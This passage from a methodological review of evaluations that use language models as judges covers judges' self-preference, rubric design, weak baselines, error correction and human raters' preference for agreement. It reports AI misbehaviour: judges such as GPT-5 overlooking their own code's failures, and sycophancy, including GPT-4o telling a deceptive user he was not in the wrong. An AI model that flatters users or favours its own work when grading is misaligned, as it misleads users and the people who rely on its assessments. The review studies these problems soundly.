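Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all the judges had marked them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four main groups, though it should have fallen to about 1 if difficulty were the whole explanation. In the easiest group, GPT-5 overlooked none of its own failures.

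They also compared GPT-5 with one similar model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to overlook its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12 times as likely as Qwen3 235B's. Each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, but even the low end of each estimate's range was above 3.

This seems to conflict with Roytburg and colleagues, who found that ordinary misjudgment explained about nine-tenths of self-preference. Different models and tasks may account for some of the gap. It may also arise because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. One may crash, while the other handles every case except an unusual one that its author misunderstood. If GPT-5 wrote the second program and misunderstands the problem again as a judge, it will pass that program and fail the one that crashes, however clear the criterion is.

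More reasoning showed no sign of reducing the bias. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with low, medium or high reasoning effort, but its ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 at every setting. The uncertainty around these ratios is wide.

### Rubrics, pairwise comparison and committees

On IFEval, judges showed much stronger self-preference when they compared two answers directly than when they marked criteria, although scoring each answer as a whole did about as well as a rubric. Pombal and colleagues suggest that judges more easily recognise and favour their own answer when it appears next to a rival's. Rubrics may not have this advantage over direct comparison when used to compare response methods, because both answers then come from the judge's own model. To save money, the researchers compared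 these ways of grading only with open models, so GPT-5 was not included.

A committee reduced the bias further. The researchers took a majority vote of five judges from different families, including GPT-5, and recalculated the ratio for each member's code:

| Whose code | Ratio, judging alone | Ratio, committee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 0.95 |
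| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The committee's ratios roughly follow how well the models program. It overlooked more of the failures in GPT-5's code and fewer in Llama's and Gemma's. Much of what remains may therefore reflect the subtler faults of stronger models, which a majority of judges can miss. On IFEval, the committee's ratios were mostly lower too, but none of the changes was clear.

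The researchers found that self-preference on IFEval also fell when they dropped criteria on which judges often disagreed. A researcher who dropped criteria after grading the final answers would again be choosing the standard after seeing the results. To avoid this, the researcher has to decide which criteria to drop using judges' disagreements on a separate set of answers.

### Hiding the criteria from the generator

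A method may also win because its author, or the model itself, knew what the rubric would reward. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) prevents this in a test of whether a model acts on needs that a user has implied but not stated. Before the model replies, GPT-5.4 decides whether to score the reply and writes down what would count as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. The model under test sees only the conversation, not these criteria.

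In one dialogue, the user has finished the paperwork for an art installation and plans to load the car after work. The criteria require a useful next step based on something the user said earlier. GPT-5.5 passed by offering a packing list for the installation. Qwen3.5-397B failed with a reply that praised the plan and wished the user luck.

GPT-5.4 also graded the replies, so it might have favoured GPT-5.5, a model from the same company. To check, Harfi and colleagues took 50 of the 198 dialogues and had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 regrade seven models' replies under the same criteria. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of those models, and the average for all seven:

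| Replies by | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | **69.2** | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | **64.6** | **64.6** |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |
| Average of all seven | 57.5 | 57.4 | 58.4 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B ranked first with the other two judges. GPT-5.5, Claude and Kimi each received their highest score from the judge made by their own developer. Differences in general leniency can't explain this pattern, because the three judges gave almost the same average score. Each score has a margin of error of six or seven points, so these results don't show which model is best.

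GPT-5.5 did stay ahead under every judge on one kind of reply, those to a user announcing that the task is finished. But its lead over the second-best model shrank from 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge to 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi. The size of the lead therefore still depended on the judge, even though the hidden criteria were fixed in advance.

Hiding the criteria from a model changes what its score means, but an answer written to fit them isn't necessarily worse for readers. In a separate experiment, Harfi and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the criteria and had it rewrite its replies to users who had finished. People preferred the new replies in 80% of the 144 comparisons that had a winner, so the criteria evidently described something people want. But when a model has read the criteria, a high score shows only that it can follow them, not that it would notice the need by itself.

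In a test of response methods, different people should therefore write the method's prompt and the rubric, and neither should see what the other wrote.

### The wording of the grading instructions

Two researchers can agree on a criterion and still explain it to the judge in different amounts of detail. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured the effect of this when their ten judges marked answers to very hard questions. The shortest instructions simply asked for a verdict. The longest added principles, steps and 14 worked examples. The counts below, worked out from their error rates, cover 12,000 verdicts for each version:

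| Instructions | Accuracy | Wrong passes | Wrong failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 96.6% | 330 | 76 |
| Medium | 96.8% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 |

The researchers define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the short instructions to 52.4% with the long ones, although accuracy hardly changed. Nine of the ten judges became stricter. Wrong passes fell by a quarter and wrong failures tripled.

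The long instructions were better for estimating the average score. With the short ones, wrong passes outnumbered wrong failures by 254, which overstated the share of correct answers by about 2 points. With the long ones, the two kinds of error almost cancelled out, and the overstatement was 0.2 points. A researcher choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the medium version, which overstated the share by 1.5 points.

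Some of the extra failures probably reflect a different standard. The long instructions told judges to fail an answer for a single critical error in its reasoning, even if the final answer looked plausible. The reference labels are also imperfect, because they came mostly from agreement among the judges themselves.

A rule like that may treat two response methods differently. If self-revision makes a model show its working and the plain answers give only a result, a judge that checks the working will have more grounds for failing the revised answers. So the researcher should fix the exact instructions along with the criteria, after trying them on answers from both methods.

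The judge also needs to be fixed in advance, because the same change in the wording of the grading instructions can move two judges' scores in opposite directions. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) translated the grading instructions into the language of the answers. With the same answers and rubric, this raised the average score given by Gemma 3 by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered the average given by Aya Expanse by 0.32.

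### Who writes the test?

Fixing a test in advance doesn't make it neutral if one of the models being compared wrote it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 passages in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated every passage into English. The researchers ranked the translations from first to third and measured how much better each model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests.

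A scoring program unrelated to the three models did the first round of grading. Each model still ranked higher on its own test, by 0.09 to 0.24 places on average. When each model also graded the translations of its own passages, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first.

Xu and colleagues give two reasons why writing the test helps a model. A model that writes a passage together with its translation tends to avoid text it can't translate well. Each model also has its own writing habits, which persist even when the instructions ask for varied topics and styles. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's passages became heavily repetitive, and models translated their own repetitive passages better than other models did.

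The researchers chose languages in which the models are weak. They expect less bias in languages such as English, where models write more varied text. The tests also consisted of passages to translate, so applying the result to written criteria is an inference.

In a comparison of response methods, one model answers every question under both methods, so questions that suit the model should help both about equally. Criteria written by the model are a bigger concern because they can have the same gaps as its knowledge. If an interaction between two drugs is one of those gaps, the criteria won't cover it, and a revision that adds or removes a warning about it won't change the score.

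Criteria can also favor a method if they are drawn from its instructions. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 reads the prompt under test and suggests criteria for grading its answers. This is sensible for someone improving a single prompt. In a comparison with a baseline, though, the baseline answers would lose marks for not following instructions that only the method's prompt contained.

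### Can anyone know the criteria before reading the answers?

Shankar and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to fixing criteria in advance, which is that people's criteria change as they grade. They watched nine professionals who build products with language models use EvalGen on a task adapted from a real one. Participants could accept GPT-4's criteria, write their own, or grade at least five answers before choosing any. While grading, they noticed new kinds of faults and changed their minds about what they wanted. Even those who graded first kept refining their criteria later, and some changed earlier grades.

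The researchers call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade answers, but they work out their criteria by grading. The researchers conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging some of the answers.

A study of nine people on one task can't show how common or how large this drift is. The participants were also trying to build a good evaluator, and had no reason to stop improving it. But the observation is plausible, and it means that a rubric written before reading any answers may miss the faults that matter most. A researcher may not think to penalise invented personal anecdotes until a model given a persona starts producing them.

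The usual reply is to develop the criteria on one set of questions and compare the methods on another. The researcher collects pilot answers from both methods, hides which method produced each answer, and lets the graders revise the criteria for as long as they need to. The researcher then freezes the criteria, weights, grading instructions and choice of judge, and uses them to grade answers to new questions. Pilot answers from only one method would bias the rubric, because graders would learn to spot that method's faults and miss the other's.

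The pilot has to be large enough to reveal the important faults. If a fault appears in 5% of a method's answers, the probability of missing it in *n* answers is 0.95ⁿ:

| Pilot answers per method | 5 | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing the fault | 77% | 36% | 5% |

The five answers that EvalGen requires are enough to get started but not to finalize a rubric. Even 60 answers would miss most faults that occur once in 1,000, and the drift that Shankar and colleagues saw may continue after any pilot. If graders find a serious new fault during the main test, the researcher can report it separately, leave the planned result unchanged, and add a criterion for the next set of answers.

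## What does reporting the baseline's wins show?

A researcher who fixes the criteria in advance can still publish only the results that favour the new method. A fuller report gives the method's wins, ties and losses for every planned criterion and every kind of question, with a margin of error for each difference. It also includes some examples of answers where the baseline did better.

Suppose a judge compares the accuracy of revised and plain answers to 40 requests for advice and 60 factual questions:

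| Questions | Revised wins | Ties | Plain wins | Lead of revision, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice (40) | 30 | 6 | 4 | +65 (45 to 85) |
| Factual (60) | 18 | 14 | 28 | −17 (−38 to +5) |
| All (100) | 48 | 20 | 32 | +16 (−1 to +33) |

With *W* wins and *L* losses in *n* comparisons, the lead and its margin are:

**lead = (W − L) / n, give or take 1.96 × √(W + L − (W − L)² / n) / n**

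A researcher could truthfully write that revision won 60% of the comparisons that had a winner (48 of 80). That sentence leaves out the ties and the plain answers' lead on factual questions. The breakdown also shows that the factual result is uncertain, because its interval includes zero. Splitting the results into many small groups widens each group's margin of error and makes it more likely that one group will show a gain or a loss by chance.

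The researcher also needs a rule for choosing which examples to print, such as drawing them at random or taking the largest wins on each side. Without a rule, the researcher can pick the method's most impressive answers and the baseline's most trivial wins.

### Losses that an average hides

Studies of expert personas show why the breakdown matters. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, told models to answer as an expert in the subject of each question. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, scored the answers to the MT-Bench questions from 1 to 10. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

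| Category | No persona | Expert persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 7.30 | 7.70 | +0.40 |
| Science and engineering | 7.95 | 8.55 | +0.60 |
| Extraction | 6.15 | 6.35 | +0.20 |
| Writing | 7.20 | 7.30 | +0.10 |
| Role-play | 7.55 | 7.65 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | 8.50 | 8.35 | −0.15 |
| Coding | 7.40 | 6.75 | −0.65 |
| Humanities | 8.40 | 7.55 | −0.85 |
| Average | 7.56 | 7.53 | −0.03 |

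The persona seems to have helped in five categories and hurt in three, but these effects roughly cancelled out in the average. The same cancelling happened on a larger scale when the researchers combined these scores with two other kinds of test. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.7% to 69.0% and the rate at which the model refused harmful requests rose from 60.3% to 67.3%, but the overall score moved only from 71.8 to 72.2.

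Each MT-Bench category has just ten questions, so the changes in category scores are uncertain. The coding scores have margins of 0.58 and 1.0, which are large compared with the drop of 0.65. The MMLU loss is more certain because answers are graded against an answer key, but a breakdown of the results can still reveal a problem with the test. With expert personas, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The personas may have disrupted how the model gave its answers more than what it knew.

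*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with known answers, so it needed no judges. It counted the tasks on which an expert persona made a model significantly better, significantly worse or neither. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 10 of the 27 tasks (37%) with one kind of expert persona and getting worse on none. When the personas were experts in very narrow fields, Gemma-2-27B got worse on six tasks (22%) and improved on three. Chance alone would produce about one significant loss in 27 tasks.

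The researchers count a persona as successful on a task if it does no significant harm, and by that standard success rates range from 78% to 100%. This suits their question of whether expert personas are safe to use. Testing whether personas help would require counting ties separately, because a persona that changed nothing would score 100%. The researchers also reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance. Some had no plain baseline, so those papers could not have reported a baseline win.

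Losses can be much larger than these. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) took prompts for two small models and added general rules for good answers. When Qwen 2.5 answered from supplied documents and cited them, the number of acceptable answers fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. A program had generated the 30 cases from a smaller handwritten set, so they are not independent, but a drop of 17 is hard to attribute to chance. On a different task, data extraction, stricter instructions about output format improved both models' results.

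An average can also hide effects on single questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), researchers put each question to GPT-4o and a smaller version 100 times, sometimes politely and sometimes as a command. Success rates on many questions clearly differed between the two wordings, but the differences cancelled out across the whole test. The researchers did not adjust for the number of questions they compared, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

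### How common are weak baselines and missing losses?

The best evidence comes from research outside language models. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 compared against a weak baseline, meaning a version of the standard method that performed worse than it could have. Many timed a highly accurate standard solver against a less accurate new one, although the standard solver can also run faster at lower accuracy.

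McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. One claimed speed-up of 1,000 times shrank to 7 times, and a method that had looked 24 times faster was 10 times slower.

McGreivy and Hakim also found a way to estimate how many losses go unreported. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique, are known to be slower than standard methods on these problems. Of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 61 compared speeds in the abstract. Only 5 of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks did so, and only 7 of the 60 compared speeds anywhere. If researchers reported good and bad results equally often, the two groups would compare speeds at about the same rate. The groups may differ in other ways, and McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence rather than proof.

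Research on language models has had similar trouble. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers claiming that extra training had improved models' reasoning. The papers reported much lower scores for the original models than other researchers had, which made the training look effective. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several retrained versions of one small model. One was reported to have gained 10–15% on competition mathematics, but the retest found no significant improvement over the original. These cases concern training rather than prompts, but a researcher testing a prompt can neglect the baseline in the same way.

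A baseline can also be too strong for the question. Researchers often measure the benefit of step-by-step reasoning against a baseline in which they ask the model for only the final answer, but many models write out their reasoning anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared this baseline with a forced one, in which they began the answer for the model and cut it off after at most 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, step-by-step reasoning raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its built-in reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the usual baseline and 16.0 over the forced one.

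Most of that gap comes from reasoning that was already in the baseline. Qwen4-Max wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of the questions where it was supposed to give only a result. If those answers are about as good as reasoned ones, reasoning can help only on the other 21%, which predicts a gain of 16.0 × 0.21, or 3.4 points.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a method appears to help. Ariel and colleagues showed 29 models five example questions with bare answers before each school mathematics problem. Average accuracy fell by 5.7 points when the models were free to write at length and rose by 2.9 points when they were not. In the first case, the examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning unprompted. Comparing against the usual, unrestricted baseline measures what a user gains or loses by changing the prompt, while requiring direct answers isolates the effect of the examples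 on those answers. For self-revision, the researcher should therefore report how often the plain answers already contain some checking and correcting.

### Does admitting losses show that the judge is fair?

A researcher who reports some baseline wins may argue that a judge biased towards the method would not have allowed them. But a bias removes a baseline win only if it is larger than the method's real loss. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points to the method's lead on every criterion:

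| Criterion | True difference | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Tone | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Clarity | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Accuracy | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Brevity | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Average | −0.12 | +0.18 |

The baseline is better on brevity, clarity and accuracy, but the judge scores it higher only on brevity. The average difference changes sign, so a method that makes answers slightly worse appears to improve them. A researcher can honestly report the baseline's win on brevity and still be wrong about clarity, accuracy and the overall result.

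Since the judge's error favours the method, the method's real loss on brevity must be at least as large as the reported one, and here it is twice as large. This reasoning fails if the judge's bias changes direction between criteria. For example, a judge might overrate the depth of the method's answers because they are long, then mark them down too harshly for brevity.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the science persona produced a structured format closer to what the judge expected, without adding knowledge. If they are right, part of the 0.60-point gain in that category may reflect the judge's bias. That bias can't explain the loss on MMLU, because no judge was involved.

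Baseline wins are weak evidence that a judge is fair, because fair and biased judges both report them. In the table, a fair judge would have reported three and the biased judge reported one. Readers can't tell the two judges apart from the count unless they already know how many criteria the baseline should win, which is what the study was meant to find out. In the earlier 58-to-42 example, the judge gave the baseline 42 wins, but the method's whole lead was still grading error.

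Asking how much bias would overturn each reported win is more useful. In the table, a judge's bias of more than 0.1 points would erase the lead in accuracy, but erasing the lead in depth would take at least 0.5. Readers can compare these limits with known differences between judges. In the persona study by Ji and colleagues, the gain in expert depth varied by 0.32 points depending on the judge. A bias that large would erase the reported gains in clarity and accuracy.

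### Correcting for the judge's errors

To measure the bias directly, a researcher can have people label a sample of the comparisons and count how often the judge gets them right. Two rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of the method's real wins that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of the baseline's real wins that it recognises. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening tests:

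**corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the 58-to-42 example, the judge's sensitivity is 0.96 and its specificity 0.80. The corrected share is (0.58 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.38 / 0.76, or 50%, which is the true result.

If the baseline had deserved every win, the judge would still have given the method 20% of them, so the formula's numerator subtracts that 20% from the method's reported share. As the method's true share rises from 0 to 100%, its reported share rises only from 20% to 96%. Dividing by that range, 0.76, converts the result back to a scale of 0 to 100%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the range is zero, and no formula can recover the true share because the judge's verdicts contain no information about it.

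Correcting the result also makes it less certain. Suppose the judge grades 100 comparisons and people label another 100, in which each side has 50 real wins. The uncorrected 58% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the corrected 50% has one of about 15. Having the judge grade thousands more comparisons would reduce the corrected margin to about 8 points but no further, because there would still be only 100 human labels.

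The judge may not be worth using, because people's verdicts on those 100 comparisons would on their own give the method's win rate to within about 10 points. The judge helps only if it is accurate enough and grades many more questions than people do. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a condition under which a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both, even when the two methods are evenly matched. None of the seven judges tested in the paper on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier set of questions.

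When a judge marks each answer separately as good or bad, the researcher needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each method. In Schultzberg's example, the share of good outputs rose from 63% to 65%, but the judge was harsher on the new version's good outputs. If the researcher corrects both versions' scores with the old version's error rates, the new version comes out at 62.7%, so the improvement still looks like a decline. Using the new version's own rates gives the correct 65%.

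*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a more extreme case with real data. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions had known answers, so the true difference was also known:

| Estimate | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
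| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models with the same error rates made the wrong result worse and left it looking certain. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity on Gemma's answers added up to only 1.09.

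The last row uses a different correction, which starts from the average of the human labels for each model and then adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled answers, giving those verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. This correction found the right winner but made the lead three times too large. For cases like this, the paper recommends making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction with the most convenient result.

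A judge's accuracy can also depend on the kind of writing. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared situation reports written by professionals and by models. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.76 on the professionals' reports but 0.47 on the models' reports. A researcher testing a persona should therefore check the judge against human labels on answers written with and without the persona.

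All of these corrections bring the judge's results into line with the labels, even if the labels are wrong. If the baseline really wins 50 of 100 comparisons but human labelers mistakenly give 5 of those wins to the method, a perfect correction will report a 55% win rate for the method instead of 50%. Human labels have their own faults, and labels from another model may repeat the judge's mistakes.

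### How many studies check their judge?

Few studies collect the labels that a correction needs. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues reviewed papers on text generation and found 679 that used a model as a judge. Of these, 254 (37%) compared the model's judgments with people's. Another 179 used both a judge and human raters but never reported how well the two agreed. In about three-quarters of those 179, the judge and the raters had assessed at least one of the same qualities, so the researchers could have made the comparison from data they already had.

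Existing checks often cover overall quality, where judges do best. In a sample of 70 papers that Yang and colleagues read by hand, the typical correlation between judges and people was moderately high for overall quality but about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. A study that reports wins and losses by criterion therefore needs to check its judge on each criterion. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) gives the same advice and also recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity, not just an overall correlation.

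Medical studies have done no better, although errors in medicine can harm patients. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used a model as a judge. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the rest typically had three. Thirty-six did not test the judge for any bias. Only one tested whether the judge favoured long answers, and two tested whether it favoured its own answers.

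## Do human raters reward agreement over accuracy?

Human labels can themselves favour one response method over another, because people may prefer an answer that takes their side.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic model may agree with a false claim, for example by explaining how sound travels through a vacuum. It may also approve of conduct that deserves criticism. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who had deceived a girlfriend of two years by pretending to be broke and unemployed. GPT-4o replied that the user was not in the wrong and seemed to have "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

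Researchers can't check a judgment about someone's conduct against a known answer, as they can with a factual claim, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which an online community had sided with one party and presented each from both parties' points of view. On average, the 11 models they tested gave both parties a verdict of "not in the wrong" in 48% of the conflicts. Unusual moral standards can't explain this, because the answers favored whichever party was asking.

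Researchers disagree about which behaviors are sycophantic. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem. Most agreed that deferring to a user's opinions counts, but they disagreed about softened criticism and a reassuring tone. The definition used affects how models rank. One benchmark, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while *ELEPHANT* ranks Gemini as the least.

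### How a franker method can lose

Suppose a prompt tells the model to correct users' mistakes. When a user is mistaken, the share of answers that correct the mistake rises from 50% to 90%. Each correction makes an answer 1 point better, but users take off 1.5 points for being contradicted. In the formula for the measured difference, the result is:

**measured difference = 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1.5) = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2**

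The prompt worked as intended but lost to the baseline. If it had led the model to correct every mistake, it would have lost by 0.25, so its score falls as the model corrects more mistakes.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran a comparison much like this one. They gave GPT-5.4-mini an "objective" prompt that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic prompt, a strongly sycophantic one, or no special prompt. Benchmarks confirmed that the prompts changed the model's behaviour:

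| Prompt | Agreed with users' stated opinions | Accuracy after users pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None (baseline) | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one study, 200 people each used one version of the model to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people each used one version to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than every other version, and less trustworthy than the baseline. A researcher who chose a prompt by user satisfaction would therefore have rejected the objective one, even though it was 22 points more accurate under pressure.

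The participants' ratings were not necessarily mistaken, though. The accuracy figures come from separate factual questions, while the policy questions had no right answer. A model graded the final emails as about equally good under every prompt, so participants may not have benefited from the objective version's bluntness.

Participants also did not rate the openly sycophantic versions above the baseline, which counts against the idea that more flattery always earns more approval. However, the baseline already agreed with users most of the time, and with only about 50 people per version, each study could have missed a modest preference.

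### Can people spot a false answer that agrees with the user?

In an early experiment, described in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can recognise the truth when a well-written answer denies it. They collected 266 misconceptions and imagined a user stating each one and asking for a comment. Crowd workers chose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a sycophantic reply that argued for the misconception. Five workers judged each pair, without internet access.

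The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 replies and kept the one that scored highest with a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people will prefer.

The workers usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder to spot. Difficulty was measured by the probability Claude 2 assigned to a misconception being true, which may differ from how plausible people find it. The workers were judging answers to someone else's false belief and had no stake in being told that it was right, so their wrong choices look more like a failure to recognise the truth than a wish for agreement.

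Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It preferred the sycophantic reply to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, though this may partly reflect a preference for detail, since a bare correction gives less information than a full argument. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Both figures describe the preference model's choices, not those of human raters.

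### How do people rate advice about their own conduct?

People who ask for advice about a quarrel have more at stake than crowd workers do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on such advice. The journal version (2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being a person whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of the person's actions or agreed with the community. In the remaining experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the effect of taking the participant's side:

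| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality, 1 to 7 (95% interval) | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone also varied | 804 | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, stated author also varied | 801 | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict | 800 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | +25% | −10% |

In the first and last of these experiments, participants also trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. A friendlier tone did not significantly change the quality ratings, so participants preferred the sycophantic replies for what they said about the dispute.

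Asking raters whether an answer is unbiased may not help detect sycophancy. When participants described the models in their own words, they used words like "objective" and "fair" about as often for the sycophantic model as for the other model.

The imagined disputes are the clearest evidence of bias, because the community's verdict serves as a reference label and participants gave the higher rating to the reply that contradicted it. The real conflicts had no such label, and the critical version of the model condemned whatever the participant had done. It was therefore probably unfair to some participants, who had good reason to rate it lower. None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so they show that people prefer approval to disapproval, which is not quite the same as preferring flattery to honest advice.

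In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people describe a personal situation and then discuss it briefly with three versions of GPT-4o, labelled only A, B and C. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the critical version pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

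People who chose the comforting version were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but not significantly more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to praise its objectivity. Wanting to continue a comforting conversation is reasonable, and it becomes a confound only if a researcher treats that choice as evidence of better advice.

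A second experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that the wording of the question matters. They had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version and rate the support they received. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary:

| Kind of support | Sycophantic version's lead |
|---|---|
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.73 |
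| Emotional (understanding, care) | 0.54 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice, new perspectives) | 0.07 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance, so feeling supported evidently did not raise participants' ratings of the information. But in a separate three-week study, people who used the sycophantic version rated their conversations as more helpful than people who used the neutral version did. People may therefore count the comfort of being understood when they rate helpfulness in general, but not when they rate practical advice. This is an inference, because the two studies also differed in length and in the situations people discussed.

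### What do ordinary votes show?

These experiments deliberately set agreement against criticism, but most everyday comparisons do not. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers acted as the user. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on answers to their own requests. Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries to study differences in values.

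A model judged whether each claim a user made was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The researchers then calculated an agreement gap:

**agreement gap = share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more − share in which it agreed less**

| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
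| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, and raters' preference for agreement is often justified, because much of it comes from cases where the user was right. Preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree when they should have objected, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to object to something valid, by 0.7 to 4.1 points.

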